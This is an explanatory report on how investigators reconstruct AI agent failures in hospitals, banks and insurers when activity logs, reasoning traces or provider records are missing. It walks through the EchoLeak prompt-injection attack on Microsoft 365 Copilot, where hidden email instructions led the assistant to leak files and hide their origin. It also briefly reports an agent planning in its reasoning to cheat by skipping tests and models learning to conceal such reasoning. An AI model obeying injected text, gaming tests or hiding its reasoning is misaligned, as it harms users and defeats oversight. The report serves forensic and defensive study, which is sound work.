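# Investigating AI agent failures in healthcare and finance when records are missing, and the effect on public trust

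## What an investigation needs to know about an agent's actions

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through other software, with limited human direction. A chatbot answers questions, whereas an agent can also query a patient database, send an email or issue a payment. The developer, which builds the model or the agent, is usually a different organisation from the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, which uses the agent. When an agent causes harm, investigators need records to establish what it did, on whose authority and why, but the software around the agent may not have kept them.

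Suppose a hospital uses an agent to handle repeat prescriptions. One evening the agent reads a patient's file, checks the pharmacy's stock and orders a blood thinner under the login of the doctor on duty. The order is for twice the patient's usual dose. Five days later the patient returns with internal bleeding, and the hospital asks a safety officer to find out how it happened.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five questions for anyone auditing an agent, and all five apply here. First, the officer must find out what happened: the agent may have ordered the double dose itself, or the pharmacy's software may have altered a correct order on arrival. Second, she needs the context. The agent may have first ordered the right dose, been refused because those tablets were out of stock, and tried again with stronger ones. Third, she must decide whether the agent broke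 a rule. If hospital policy requires a doctor's approval for any change of dose, she needs a record of approvals. Without one, she cannot tell whether the agent broke the policy, which is a different finding from "no violation". Fourth, she must decide who is responsible, which could be the doctor whose login the agent used, the hospital that gave it the login, or the company that built it. Fifth, she must ask whether she can trust the evidence, since a log that the vendor's staff can edit unnoticed weakens every answer she draws from it. The paper argues that an audit needs all five answers, because a verdict lacking any of them is either incomplete or untrustworthy.

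### From an instruction to an effect in the world

The officer has to work from whatever the agent's run left behind. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's machine and can send email, control a browser and execute commands. They gave it a series of tasks on a virtual machine and compared disk images from before and after each one, which let them match files to the steps that produced them.

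A run begins with an instruction from a person or a timer. OpenClaw stores the text and time of a user's message and, for some channels such as Telegram, the sender's name and account number. Scheduled jobs have their own run history, so an investigator can identify activity that no user had just requested.

Next the scaffold assembles the model's input. The scaffold is the ordinary software that feeds the model inputs and carries out its requests. It combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) with the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, stored memories and descriptions of the available tools. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call the scaffold the harness and say that audit evidence is created and lost there. OpenClaw keeps configuration and memory files on disk but does not save the assembled input, so an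 investigator has to approximate that input from the files.

The model then produces its output, which may begin with a chain of thought (reasoning written before it answers or acts). It then either replies or makes a tool call, which is a single request to outside software, such as a database query or a payment. OpenClaw's files can preserve the output, the model's name and version, and some of the reasoning. But OpenClaw can store only what the model's provider sends back, and Gruber and Hilgert found that providers of current flagship models send summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text.

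When the scaffold carries out a tool call, OpenClaw writes two entries. One contains the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier, and the other contains the same identifier with the result, a time and an error flag. These entries describe the action only at the agent's level. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) points out that one agent function typically corresponds to many calls inside the application's code, and that developers often log those calls only partially. The hospital's officer might find an entry for a successful order but nothing about a default value that the ordering software filled in.

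The order takes effect at the pharmacy, whose records show it as it arrived. The hospital does not control those records. The tool's result goes back into the model's input and the cycle repeats, often many times. The scaffold may also save facts to a memory that later runs will read. On a long run, it may replace older turns with a summary, a step that engineers call compaction.

An agent's activity log stores its inputs, outputs and tool calls, with their times and identifiers. A trace links the entries from one run in order. Commercial monitoring platforms capture tool calls, exchanges with the model and delays, according to *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). When an event triggers the agent and nobody watches it work, the only record of its reasoning is whatever these platforms capture.

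### Traceability, auditability and accountability

A good trace lets an investigator follow an outcome back through the records to the actions, inputs and people behind it. The degree to which she can do this is called traceability, but standards differ in how much the term covers. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a software engineering standard quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), defines it only as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between logical entities, such as a requirement and the element that fulfils it. A security principle from NIST, the US standards institute, goes further, holding that one should be able to trace a security-relevant action to the entity on whose behalf the system takes it.

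The safety officer could trace the order to the agent's run and the doctor's login and still be unable to defend her findings, because the log might contain no approvals or might not be protected against later editing. The system would then lack auditability, which means keeping enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to check the system's conduct and assign responsibility. Someone has to build this in before the incident. Nian and colleagues propose formal measures of auditability and use "auditing" only for the work that comes afterwards.

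Accountability is the purpose of both. For Nian and colleagues, it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) has a stricter definition, which requires identifiable actors, a body that can question them, and the possibility of consequences. If the officer proves that the vendor's scaffold doubled the dose, she has achieved accountability in the first sense, but not in the second until the hospital, a regulator or a court can act on what she found. Nian and colleagues' central claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, holds under either definition because both depend on records. Under the stricter one, however, auditability does not guarantee accountability, because even excellent records do not give anyone the power to use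 them.

### Causes, and the information that tests them

Even a complete account of what an agent did may not explain why it did it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for investigating the causes. The framework draws on "human factors" methods used in fields such as aviation, which trace an accident's causes from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error. It starts from the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

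System factors are the causes that stay the same from one use to the next: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. A single fault in one of these can cause many similar incidents. In May 2025, for instance, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Even the developer may struggle to identify such a cause. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem.

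Contextual factors are specific to a deployment. They include how the user framed the task, which tools the agent could use and what information it read. Ezell and colleagues describe a hypothetical customer support agent that normally looks up a buyer's order history but gives generic advice whenever a rate limit blocks the lookup.

Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution. The term refers to observable flaws in what the agent produced and does not imply a human-like mind. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the system and its context, so an investigation that concludes only that "the agent misread the file" is incomplete. In the hospital, a scaffold that cut off the end of the patient's file would be a system factor, an ambiguous message from the stock database would be a contextual factor, and mistaking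 that message for a dosing instruction would be an error of understanding. All three could occur together, and different parties would need to fix them.

Ezell and colleagues match hypotheses about what caused a failure to three categories of information: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
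|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity logs:** system prompts, logs of scaffold components | Yes | No | No |
| **Activity logs:** user prompts, outside information the agent read | No | Yes | No |
| **Activity logs:** reasoning traces, responses and actions, times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **System documentation and access:** documents, change logs, system artifacts | Yes | No | No |
| **System documentation and access:** exact configuration, access to the model (mainly for reconstruction) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
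| **Tool information:** version, permissions, state, errors | No | Yes | No |

The table's last column has the least evidence. An investigator who has every prompt and tool manual, but not the model's outputs or reasoning, can learn a lot about the circumstances of an error but almost nothing about the error itself. Reasoning traces are also weaker evidence than the table suggests, because, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, the written reasoning does not always match what drove the action.

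Much of this material is sensitive, so an incident report should include only the exact model and system version, a description of the tools, and activity logs with private details removed. Developers and deployers should keep the rest and provide it to investigators on request: full inputs and outputs for every component, a change log for each version, and the state of a tool before, during and after the agent used it. Only the user can supply some facts, such as which accounts the agent had permission to access.

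### What the public record of EchoLeak leaves open

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and other Office programs. The security start-up Aim Security made the flaw public in June 2025. Goldman (2025) describes the attack in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. An attacker sends an innocent-looking email that contains hidden instructions. Copilot scans the user's mail in the background, follows the instructions and pulls sensitive data out of internal files, without the user clicking anything. It then conceals where the instructions came from, so the user cannot trace what happened. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. If so, EchoLeak was a hazard in the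 OECD's terms, although Ezell and colleagues label it an incident.

The official notice helps little with identifying causes. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the vulnerability entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and describes it in one sentence, as a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network.

Ezell and colleagues could establish from public sources that Copilot's scaffold neither caught the malicious input nor stopped the confidential output, but not why, because the design of those defences is not public. They knew that the attacker had placed a request in a mailbox open to Copilot, but had no good description of which emails would trigger the failure. Two explanations remained for the cognitive failure. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it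 may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These could well need different repairs, because clearer marking of untrusted text would address the first but might do nothing for the second.

Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, which sells protection against such attacks, told Goldman that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". That may well be true of agents in general, but it does not identify which of Copilot's defences failed. His team had spent about three months reverse-engineering the product. Microsoft, with full access, needed five months to repair it, and found further problems in May after a first attempt in April. To find out which defences failed, Ezell and colleagues would want logs showing the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs, as well as the model's reasoning traces and the change logs for the defences and the patch.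 Without these records, outsiders also cannot judge whether the patch was adequate.

### Why agents are harder to investigate than conventional software

Investigators of ordinary software also find evidence that is scattered and short-lived. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) acknowledge that existing forensic standards deal with such evidence. They call for additions to the standards, which do not cover prompts, retrieved text or model weights in any detail.

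Length adds to the difficulty because the decisive mistake may come many steps before the harmful action. Nian and colleagues note that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The hospital's log may show the stock check just before the double dose. That order suggests a link, but the officer still has to infer that the check led to the dose.

The agent's inputs also change between runs, sometimes because the agent itself rewrote them. The same request can therefore produce a different action a week later, for reasons that can't be found in the program's code. Gruber and Hilgert could recover earlier versions of OpenClaw's memory files from the transcript when the agent had made the edits with its own tools, but edits that a user made directly left no such entry.

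An investigation also needs to know on whose authority an agent acted. An agent often uses somebody else's credentials, so the pharmacy's system records a doctor as the one acting. The delegation chain from the user through the agent to further agents, tools and services can be long. Nian and colleagues describe how the record of its origin can be lost when one agent hands a task to a second, the second calls an outside service, and the log records the call but not who began the task. In OpenClaw, when the main agent starts a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions "user". An investigator who relied on that label would attribute a machine's instruction to a person, unless she linked the two sessions through their identifiers.

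Running an agent again may not reproduce its original actions. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical requests under fixed conditions, the agent sometimes handled a reminder request by creating a scheduled job and sometimes by editing a file of periodic tasks. They trace the variation to random sampling in the model, small differences in the assembled input, and changing responses from outside services. A replay, meaning a new run from the recorded starting conditions, is therefore evidence of what the agent could have done, but not proof of what it did. However, configuration files, credential stores and directory layouts were the same in every run, so an investigator can rely on finding them.

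What an investigator can establish also depends on which parts of the system they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial advisory firm whose agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare logs, prompts and retrieved documents and replay the components it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to reason from a substitute model, with much less confidence. The hospital's safety officer, like the firm, cannot inspect the model, so if the fault lies in its training, the developer has the evidence.

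## How the records of an agent's actions go missing

Evidence of an agent's run can disappear at every stage of the run and for months afterward. Some records never exist because nobody programmed the scaffold to make them. Others expire after a few weeks or are held by another company. The hospital's safety officer needs to know which records she lacks, because each missing record leaves a different question unanswered.

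### Missing and incomplete entries

An agent can act without its scaffold recording the action. Nian and colleagues want audit records to cover every tool call, outside request, file operation, database query, approval and handoff between agents. They find that monitoring tools rarely record retries, approvals or fallbacks (the alternatives an agent tries when its preferred method fails) as distinct phases of a run.

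A missing log entry can mean that a step never happened or that it happened but was not recorded. If the hospital's log shows no approval for the double dose, the officer cannot tell whether the agent never asked for one or the doctor clicked "approve" in a window that the scaffold did not log. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be needed to tell the two cases apart, but they treat the problem as unsolved.

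Organisations often discover that records are missing only after something has gone wrong. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak, a vice-president at the security company LevelBlue, says that on numerous occasions her team has asked a client for logs and been told three days later that the client could not find them or had never stored them. Some clients wrongly believed they had logged certain events. Wityak is discussing "shadow AI", tools that employees use without their employer's approval, and she gives no figures. A hospital should know more about an agent it installed itself, but it could be just as mistaken about what its systems log.

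A log can also record that a call took place but omit its arguments or its result. An entry that reads only "order placed, 19:42" would show that the agent ordered something, but not whether it asked for 5 mg or 10 mg. The officer could not tell whether the agent or the pharmacy's software had doubled the dose.

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule a machine could apply is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from every relevant log entry, however many other events the log contains. They write this as π(L) = ⊥, where π is the rule, L is the log and ⊥ means that the log is not enough to determine whether the agent complied with the rule or violated it. For example, the rule "any change of dose needs a doctor's approval" requires the old dose, the new dose and the approval. A hospital that never logs the old dose therefore cannot check this rule for any of its orders, whether or not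 they caused harm.

### Actions under somebody else's name

The pharmacy received the blood thinner order under the doctor's login. If the doctor also placed orders herself that evening, the pharmacy cannot tell from its records which orders were hers and which were the agent's. The officer can determine who placed the blood thinner order only if the hospital has its own entry for it. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record how an agent gained access to each tool, since it may have used the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself.

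For agents that work through a web browser, activity logs consist of snapshots of the screen. Ezell and colleagues note that these may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. In a payment dispute, investigators could likewise be unable to tell who agreed to the terms.

The delegation chain can break wherever work passes between agents or companies. People routinely copy an agent's output into reports, emails or ticketing systems, and Nian and colleagues point out that this removes the data about the run that produced it. A pharmacist who receives the hospital agent's request as a pasted paragraph has no identifier for tracing it to the run. When several vendors take part, each may hold only part of the trace. They also set their own deletion dates. OpenAI, for example, warns customers that data sent to an outside tool server falls under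 that service's retention policy.

Records of where an agent's instructions came from can also be lost when many users share the agent. Nian and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues (2026) on agents that serve several people through a common memory and can apply one user's material to another, even without an attacker. In a hospital, an instruction about one patient could end up in another patient's order, and the log of the second run might not show its source.

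### What the agent read and remembered

To explain the double dose, the officer needs the text the agent read. The pharmacy's stock database will have changed by the next morning, and the agent may have rewritten its own memory or replaced earlier turns with a summary. For public web pages, Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident. No such archive exists for a private stock database. So unless the scaffold saved the message the agent read, the officer cannot tell whether the message was misleading or the agent misread a clear one.

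Providers keep some of this material only briefly. OpenAI lets agents run code in hosted containers, which are temporary computers on its servers, and deletes each container's contents when it expires. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a limit of 30 days for similar containers. It also describes a feature that holds a conversation in temporary memory and deletes it within an hour of its last use. When Anthropic's model fetches a web page, the text goes back to the customer in the response. That text may not be available later, so the hospital's scaffold has to save it when it arrives.

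Evidence on a personal computer can be lost faster. Wityak told Help Net Security that if the evidence exists only in the machine's working memory, anything the user does after the incident could overwrite it.

### Reasoning that is absent or misleading

An investigator who has only the provider's summary of a model's reasoning cannot check what the summary omits. She may therefore know every action the agent took but not have the model's own explanation for them.

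The full text would also be uncertain evidence, because it may not match what drove the action. Ezell and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) for this finding. Suppose the hospital's agent had written "the patient's history supports a higher dose". That could be the reason for the order, or it could be a plausible explanation for an order triggered by a confusing stock message. The officer cannot tell which from the text alone.

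An agent's written reasoning can still be useful evidence. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents planned, in its chain of thought, to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But Baker and colleagues (2025), who reported that case, also found that when developers penalise a model for reasoning about cheating, it may learn to hide the behaviour. An incriminating passage is therefore a useful lead, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model behaved properly, particularly if the investigator does not know how the developer trained it. Both findings come from older models, so they show that the problem exists but do not measure how often it affects the agents that hospitals and banks use now.

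### Logs that expire and logs that nobody keeps

The model's provider may hold a copy of the prompts and responses, which could fill gaps in the hospital's own log. But providers generally keep these copies to detect misuse, and soon delete them. Retention periods vary by product as well as by company. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a special rule for the company's most capable models. Google's *Abuse monitoring* applies to the Gemini API, the interface through which outside software uses Google's models. Google's *Data logging and sharing* covers the logs that the API's customers can keep for themselves. Google Cloud, which sells models from several companies, has a separate policy. In autumn 2026 the standard retention periods were as follows.

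| Service | What the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, abuse monitoring | Logs that may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API, Responses | Response data, unless the customer turns storage off | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI API, Agents and Conversations | Saved state | Until deleted |
| Anthropic API, most models | No prompts or outputs by default | Not applicable |
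| Anthropic API, Covered Models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days |
| Anthropic Managed Agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Google Gemini API, abuse monitoring | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |
| Google Gemini API, customer's own logs | Requests and responses | Up to 55 days, or 7, 14 or 28 if the customer chooses |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts, if automated checks find suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |
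| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

For Anthropic's ordinary models, *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes deletion within 30 days, whereas the newer Anthropic page in the table describes no retention by default. The difference matters only to an investigator who asks for the records in the first month.

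The hospital's patient came back after five days, so the officer could still ask the provider for its copy. An accountant may not find a duplicate payment until the end of the quarter, almost three months after it was made, when the 30-day and 55-day logs are gone. Google Cloud's 90-day logs would probably not help her either, because they contain only prompts that Google's checks flagged for possible abuse, and customers with a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

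The exceptions are more useful for investigating misuse than error. When Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a violation of its usage policy, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. A mistaken dose or a duplicate payment looks like ordinary work, so the classifiers are unlikely to flag it.

Healthcare customers' records can be kept for less time than other customers'. Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions on users' own machines, from apps such as its coding tool Claude Code, for six years by default, but for only 30 days for organisations that use its arrangement for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Managed Agents transcripts last until the customer deletes them, but Managed Agents are not eligible for the HIPAA arrangement. A hospital that needs records for longer, for its own purposes or to meet a legal minimum, has to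 make and keep them itself.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider stores neither prompts nor responses after returning an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic offer such contracts to customers they approve, and Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists steps cloud customers can take to get the same result. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, since their prompts contain health data and financial records. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may then be impossible. The contract binds only the provider, so the deployer can still keep its own log, but if it does not, there may be no copy anywhere. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these contracts, but those results would not show the officer what dose the agent ordered.

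Even under a zero-retention contract, OpenAI and Anthropic may both keep data from features that need storage to work. An investigator should therefore find out which features the agent used before concluding that the provider has no data.

In summer 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to retaining data from their most capable models. On June 9 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Covered Models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In August OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a system that looks for such patterns automatically while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive an alert with the type and severity of the activity, but not the content. Neither company designed its approach for accident investigation.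 Anthropic's rule still creates a second copy of the records for a month, while OpenAI's system leaves the evidence with the customer, which may be the party under investigation.

The deployer's own logs also expire. Wityak told Help Net Security that firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to disappear first, and are frequently gone by the time a client calls in her team. These records are often the clearest evidence of what data left the organisation and when.

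### Altered logs and withdrawn models

A log that survives may not be authentic. If a hospital keeps its log in an ordinary database table, somebody could change a dose or delete an approval and leave a record that looks complete. OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Gruber and Hilgert studied, keeps its transcripts on a machine where it can run commands, so in principle it could alter them. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved falsified transcripts.

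Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed used tamper-evident logging, which makes later changes to records detectable. An organisation has to install this logging before an incident, because later analysis cannot strengthen a record's integrity.

The model itself can also become unavailable. Ezell and colleagues explain that investigators may need the same model version, running in the same environment with the same settings, to reconstruct an incident. A log may not identify that version. OpenAI lists some models by a dated snapshot, such as a version of GPT-5.5 from April 23, 2026, and others by name alone. Developers also update models without renaming them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, so a test in May could involve a different model from the one that failed in March.

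Once a provider withdraws a version, outsiders can no longer test whether the failure would recur. The provider may still have a copy, and Ezell and colleagues want developers to set up secure access for investigators, including on the provider's premises, for incidents severe enough to justify it.

### How common the gaps are

The evidence on how often records of agents' actions go missing is mostly indirect, and the most striking figures come from the weakest source. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), a blog post by the market research firm's director of content marketing, claims that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents. It also cites an unnamed industry survey in which most organisations could not verify what their agents did. The post gives no sample sizes or question wording and ends by promoting an IDC product. The 60% figure also doesn't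 measure missing records, because an organisation could log an agent thoroughly without being able to contain it.

Nian and colleagues report results from Agent Audit, a program that searches an agent's source code for security flaws without running it. An archived scan covers six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The program produced 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

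Nian and colleagues use these security flaws as a proxy for missing logs. They reason that a system with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records and that a project without basic security is unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit. This is plausible, but a project could have a vulnerable tool and still log every call to it. They call the result a lower bound, yet only 134 of the findings were in the program's highest confidence tier, and some of the rest could be false alarms. Six public codebases, several of them built for research, are also weak evidence about the agents that hospitals and banks run.

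Public accounts of real failures also have gaps. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidate reports and merged duplicates to produce 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a link and a supporting quotation, and they mark a field as unknown when the source doesn't give the information.

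In 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources do not establish what happened with the agent's safeguards. Tool access is unknown in every record. Kumar and colleagues could not analyse the agent's authority, the size of financial losses or whether anyone could reverse the action, because the sources contain too little about them. In 113 records, the agent's causal role is debatable, for example because it is unclear whether the agent acted or a person acted on its output.

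But a field marked unknown in the registry may be fully documented in a company's private log, so these figures measure what outsiders can learn. The selection is also uneven, since 285 of the records are researchers' demonstrations or responsible disclosures of flaws, and only five of those involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail. A second reviewer checked every label but could see the first reviewer's choices, which makes the check less independent. Kumar and colleagues also declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

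Developers publish little that would fill these gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 64% of the safety fields are empty for browser agents and 63% for enterprise agents, compared with 43% for chat agents. Developers disclose any safety evaluations of the agent's actions for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, according to the Index.

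These totals cover safety disclosures in general, so they do not show what share of agents have adequate logs. Developers may also describe their logging to paying customers in unpublished documents. Two other findings bear more directly on an investigation. Most of the agents do not identify themselves as AI to users or third parties by default, so a website's records may show an agent's visit as a person's. Nearly all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a change in the retention policy of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could affect the evidence available for a large part of the market.

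## What can be established from incomplete records

An investigator can still draw some conclusions from an incomplete log. She can also try to fill the gaps by rerunning the agent, studying the text it produced, or asking it what happened. How much she can establish depends more on which fields the surviving entries contain than on how many entries survive.

### Measuring a record's completeness

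Nian and colleagues pose five audit questions, each of which corresponds to a property of the record that they call a dimension of auditability. They give each dimension two measures.

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| **Action recoverability:** what happened | *Action coverage rate:* share of the relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity:* average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
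| **Lifecycle coverage:** in what context | *Phase coverage:* share of the run's phases that the record shows. *Gap burden:* total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
| **Policy checkability:** whether the agent complied | *Decidability rate:* share of the rules that the record can settle. *Detection latency:* time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| **Responsibility attribution:** who was responsible | *Attribution completeness:* share of actions with an unbroken chain back to the person who started them. *Chain depth:* average number of links recovered |
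| **Evidence integrity:** whether to trust the record | *Integrity strength:* a scale from 0 to 3. *Verification cost:* time needed to check the whole record |

A log can do well on one measure and badly on the measure paired with it. If it records every tool call but omits the arguments and results, its action coverage is 1 and its fidelity is close to 0. If it misses one phase out of ten, its phase coverage is 0.9 whether that phase lasted one step or a thousand, and only the gap burden reflects the phase's length.

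At level 0 of the integrity scale, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry is tied to the one before it by a hash, a short code computed from the earlier entry's contents, so changing one entry breaks the links that follow. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the log without relying on the organisation that kept it. A hospital that signs its log after an incident can prove that nobody has altered it since, but not that it was intact when it was signed.

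Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it meets a threshold on seven of the ten measures. The definition excludes the other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, because they describe how burdensome an audit is, not whether it is possible. The deployer sets the thresholds, but Nian and colleagues offer no method for choosing them. They also have not yet measured all five dimensions on a single deployed system.

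### One missing field in an insurer's log

Suppose an insurer's agent settles 100 car claims in a day. For each claim it reads the file, checks the policy terms and issues a payment, which makes 300 actions. A manager must approve any payment above £5,000. Twenty payments exceed that amount, so the agent opens a review window 20 times. Nian and colleagues count approvals among the relevant actions, which brings the total to 320.

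The log has an entry for each of the 320 actions but no field for approvals. The entries for the 20 reviews give the time and claim number but not the manager's name or decision.

Action coverage is therefore 320/320, or 1. To calculate record fidelity, we assume an investigator needs four fields to reconstruct any of these actions. She has all four for each of the 300 ordinary actions and two for each of the 20 reviews, so fidelity is (300 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 320, or about 0.97. The log is nearly perfect by these two measures.

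The insurer has five rules for the agent.

| Rule | Fields needed | Can the log settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| No payment exceeds the policy's limit | Amount, limit | Yes |
| The agent reads the claim file before paying | Action type, claim number, time | Yes |
| The agent pays no claim twice | Claim number, payment result | Yes |
| A manager approves every payment above £5,000 | Amount, decision | No |
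| The manager who approves a payment did not register the claim | Manager's name, name of the person who registered the claim | No |

The log is enough to settle three of the five rules, a decidability rate of 0.6. The other two rules apply to the largest payments. More logging of the same kind would not help. After a year at the current pace, the insurer would have 116,800 entries, but the decidability rate would still be 0.6.

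The example illustrates Nian and colleagues' proof that a missing field can make a rule undecidable, however much else the log contains. They concede that the result is not deep, since it follows almost directly from what it means to settle a rule. It matters in practice because the log's designers choose its fields, usually long before anyone knows which rule will be in dispute.

Even a log that contains every required field somewhere may not show whether the rule was followed. If one manager had typed "approved" into a free-text box that the log kept, the field would no longer be missing from every entry, but the other 19 decisions would still be unknown. The result also applies only to the log. The managers may remember their decisions or have confirmed them by email, and an investigator can use this evidence even though no program could check the rule automatically.

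Attribution can fail in the same log. Suppose the full chain behind each action runs from the payment software to the agent to the employee who started the batch, and the log lists only the software and the agent. The average chain depth is then 2 out of 3, but attribution completeness is 0 because no action can be traced to a person. The insurer could have recorded the approvals with little delay. Nian and colleagues tested a program that intercepts each tool call and logs any approval, and it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But it records what carried out an action rather than the full chain behind it, so its records might still not have identified the employee.

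### Running the agent again

If the hospital from the earlier example has kept the agent's inputs, its safety officer can replay the run and see whether the agent doubles the dose again. She can't expect an exact repeat, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens, but customers cannot always change it. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, August 2026) describes experiments in which the researchers set the temperature for two older models but had to accept the defaults for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

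Small differences accumulate over a long run because each choice becomes part of the input to the next. If an agent had a 99% chance of repeating its recorded choice at each step, it would reproduce a full 50-step run about 60% of the time and a 100-step run about 37% of the time. These figures are illustrative and leave out changes in the outside services that the agent consults.

The officer should therefore replay the run many times and count the failures. If the agent doubles the dose in 6 of 20 replays, she has found a fault that will recur. Twenty replays without a failure would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 14%, which is far higher than a hospital that issues thousands of prescriptions could tolerate.

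She also needs to read the log of each replay, because some failures may come from the test itself. τ-Bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, includes a score called pass^5, which credits an agent only if it completes the same task in all five attempts. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues examined the logs for the benchmark's airline tasks and found that it had understated pass^5 performance by nearly 50%.

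Replay is more informative when the investigator changes something. The officer could replace the ambiguous message from the stock database with a clear one and compare the failure rates. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such experiments add. They assembled 220 failed runs from three agent systems and kept a working copy of each system. An AI investigator read the complete trace, picked out suspicious steps and restarted the run from those points to test what would have happened otherwise. It identified the step that caused the failure in 33.3% of cases, compared with 30.3% when it could only read the trace. Its accuracy in naming the responsible component rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. The gains were small even though the investigator had the original code and configuration, which a hospital investigating a vendor's product would probably lack.

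Redaction can also corrupt an investigation's findings. Organisations mask passwords and personal data in their logs, so anyone replaying a run must choose a value for each masked field. *TraceCompiler* (2026) analyses 168 runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents, whose logs mask the tokens that prove an agent has logged in. Where it could, the replay software filled each gap with a token from the same app's login. An analysis of the replays then seemed to show that knowing the app helps to trace where a token came from. The paper withdraws that claim because the replay software had created the pattern. An investigator who fills a masked field with the most likely value could likewise mistake her own assumption for a finding.

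### Recovering authorship from surviving text

Sometimes the only surviving evidence is a document that several agents wrote, such as a discharge summary pasted into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called implicit execution tracing for working out which agent wrote which part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of its next tokens as it writes, leaving a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a 64-token window across the document, scores the text against each agent's pattern and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

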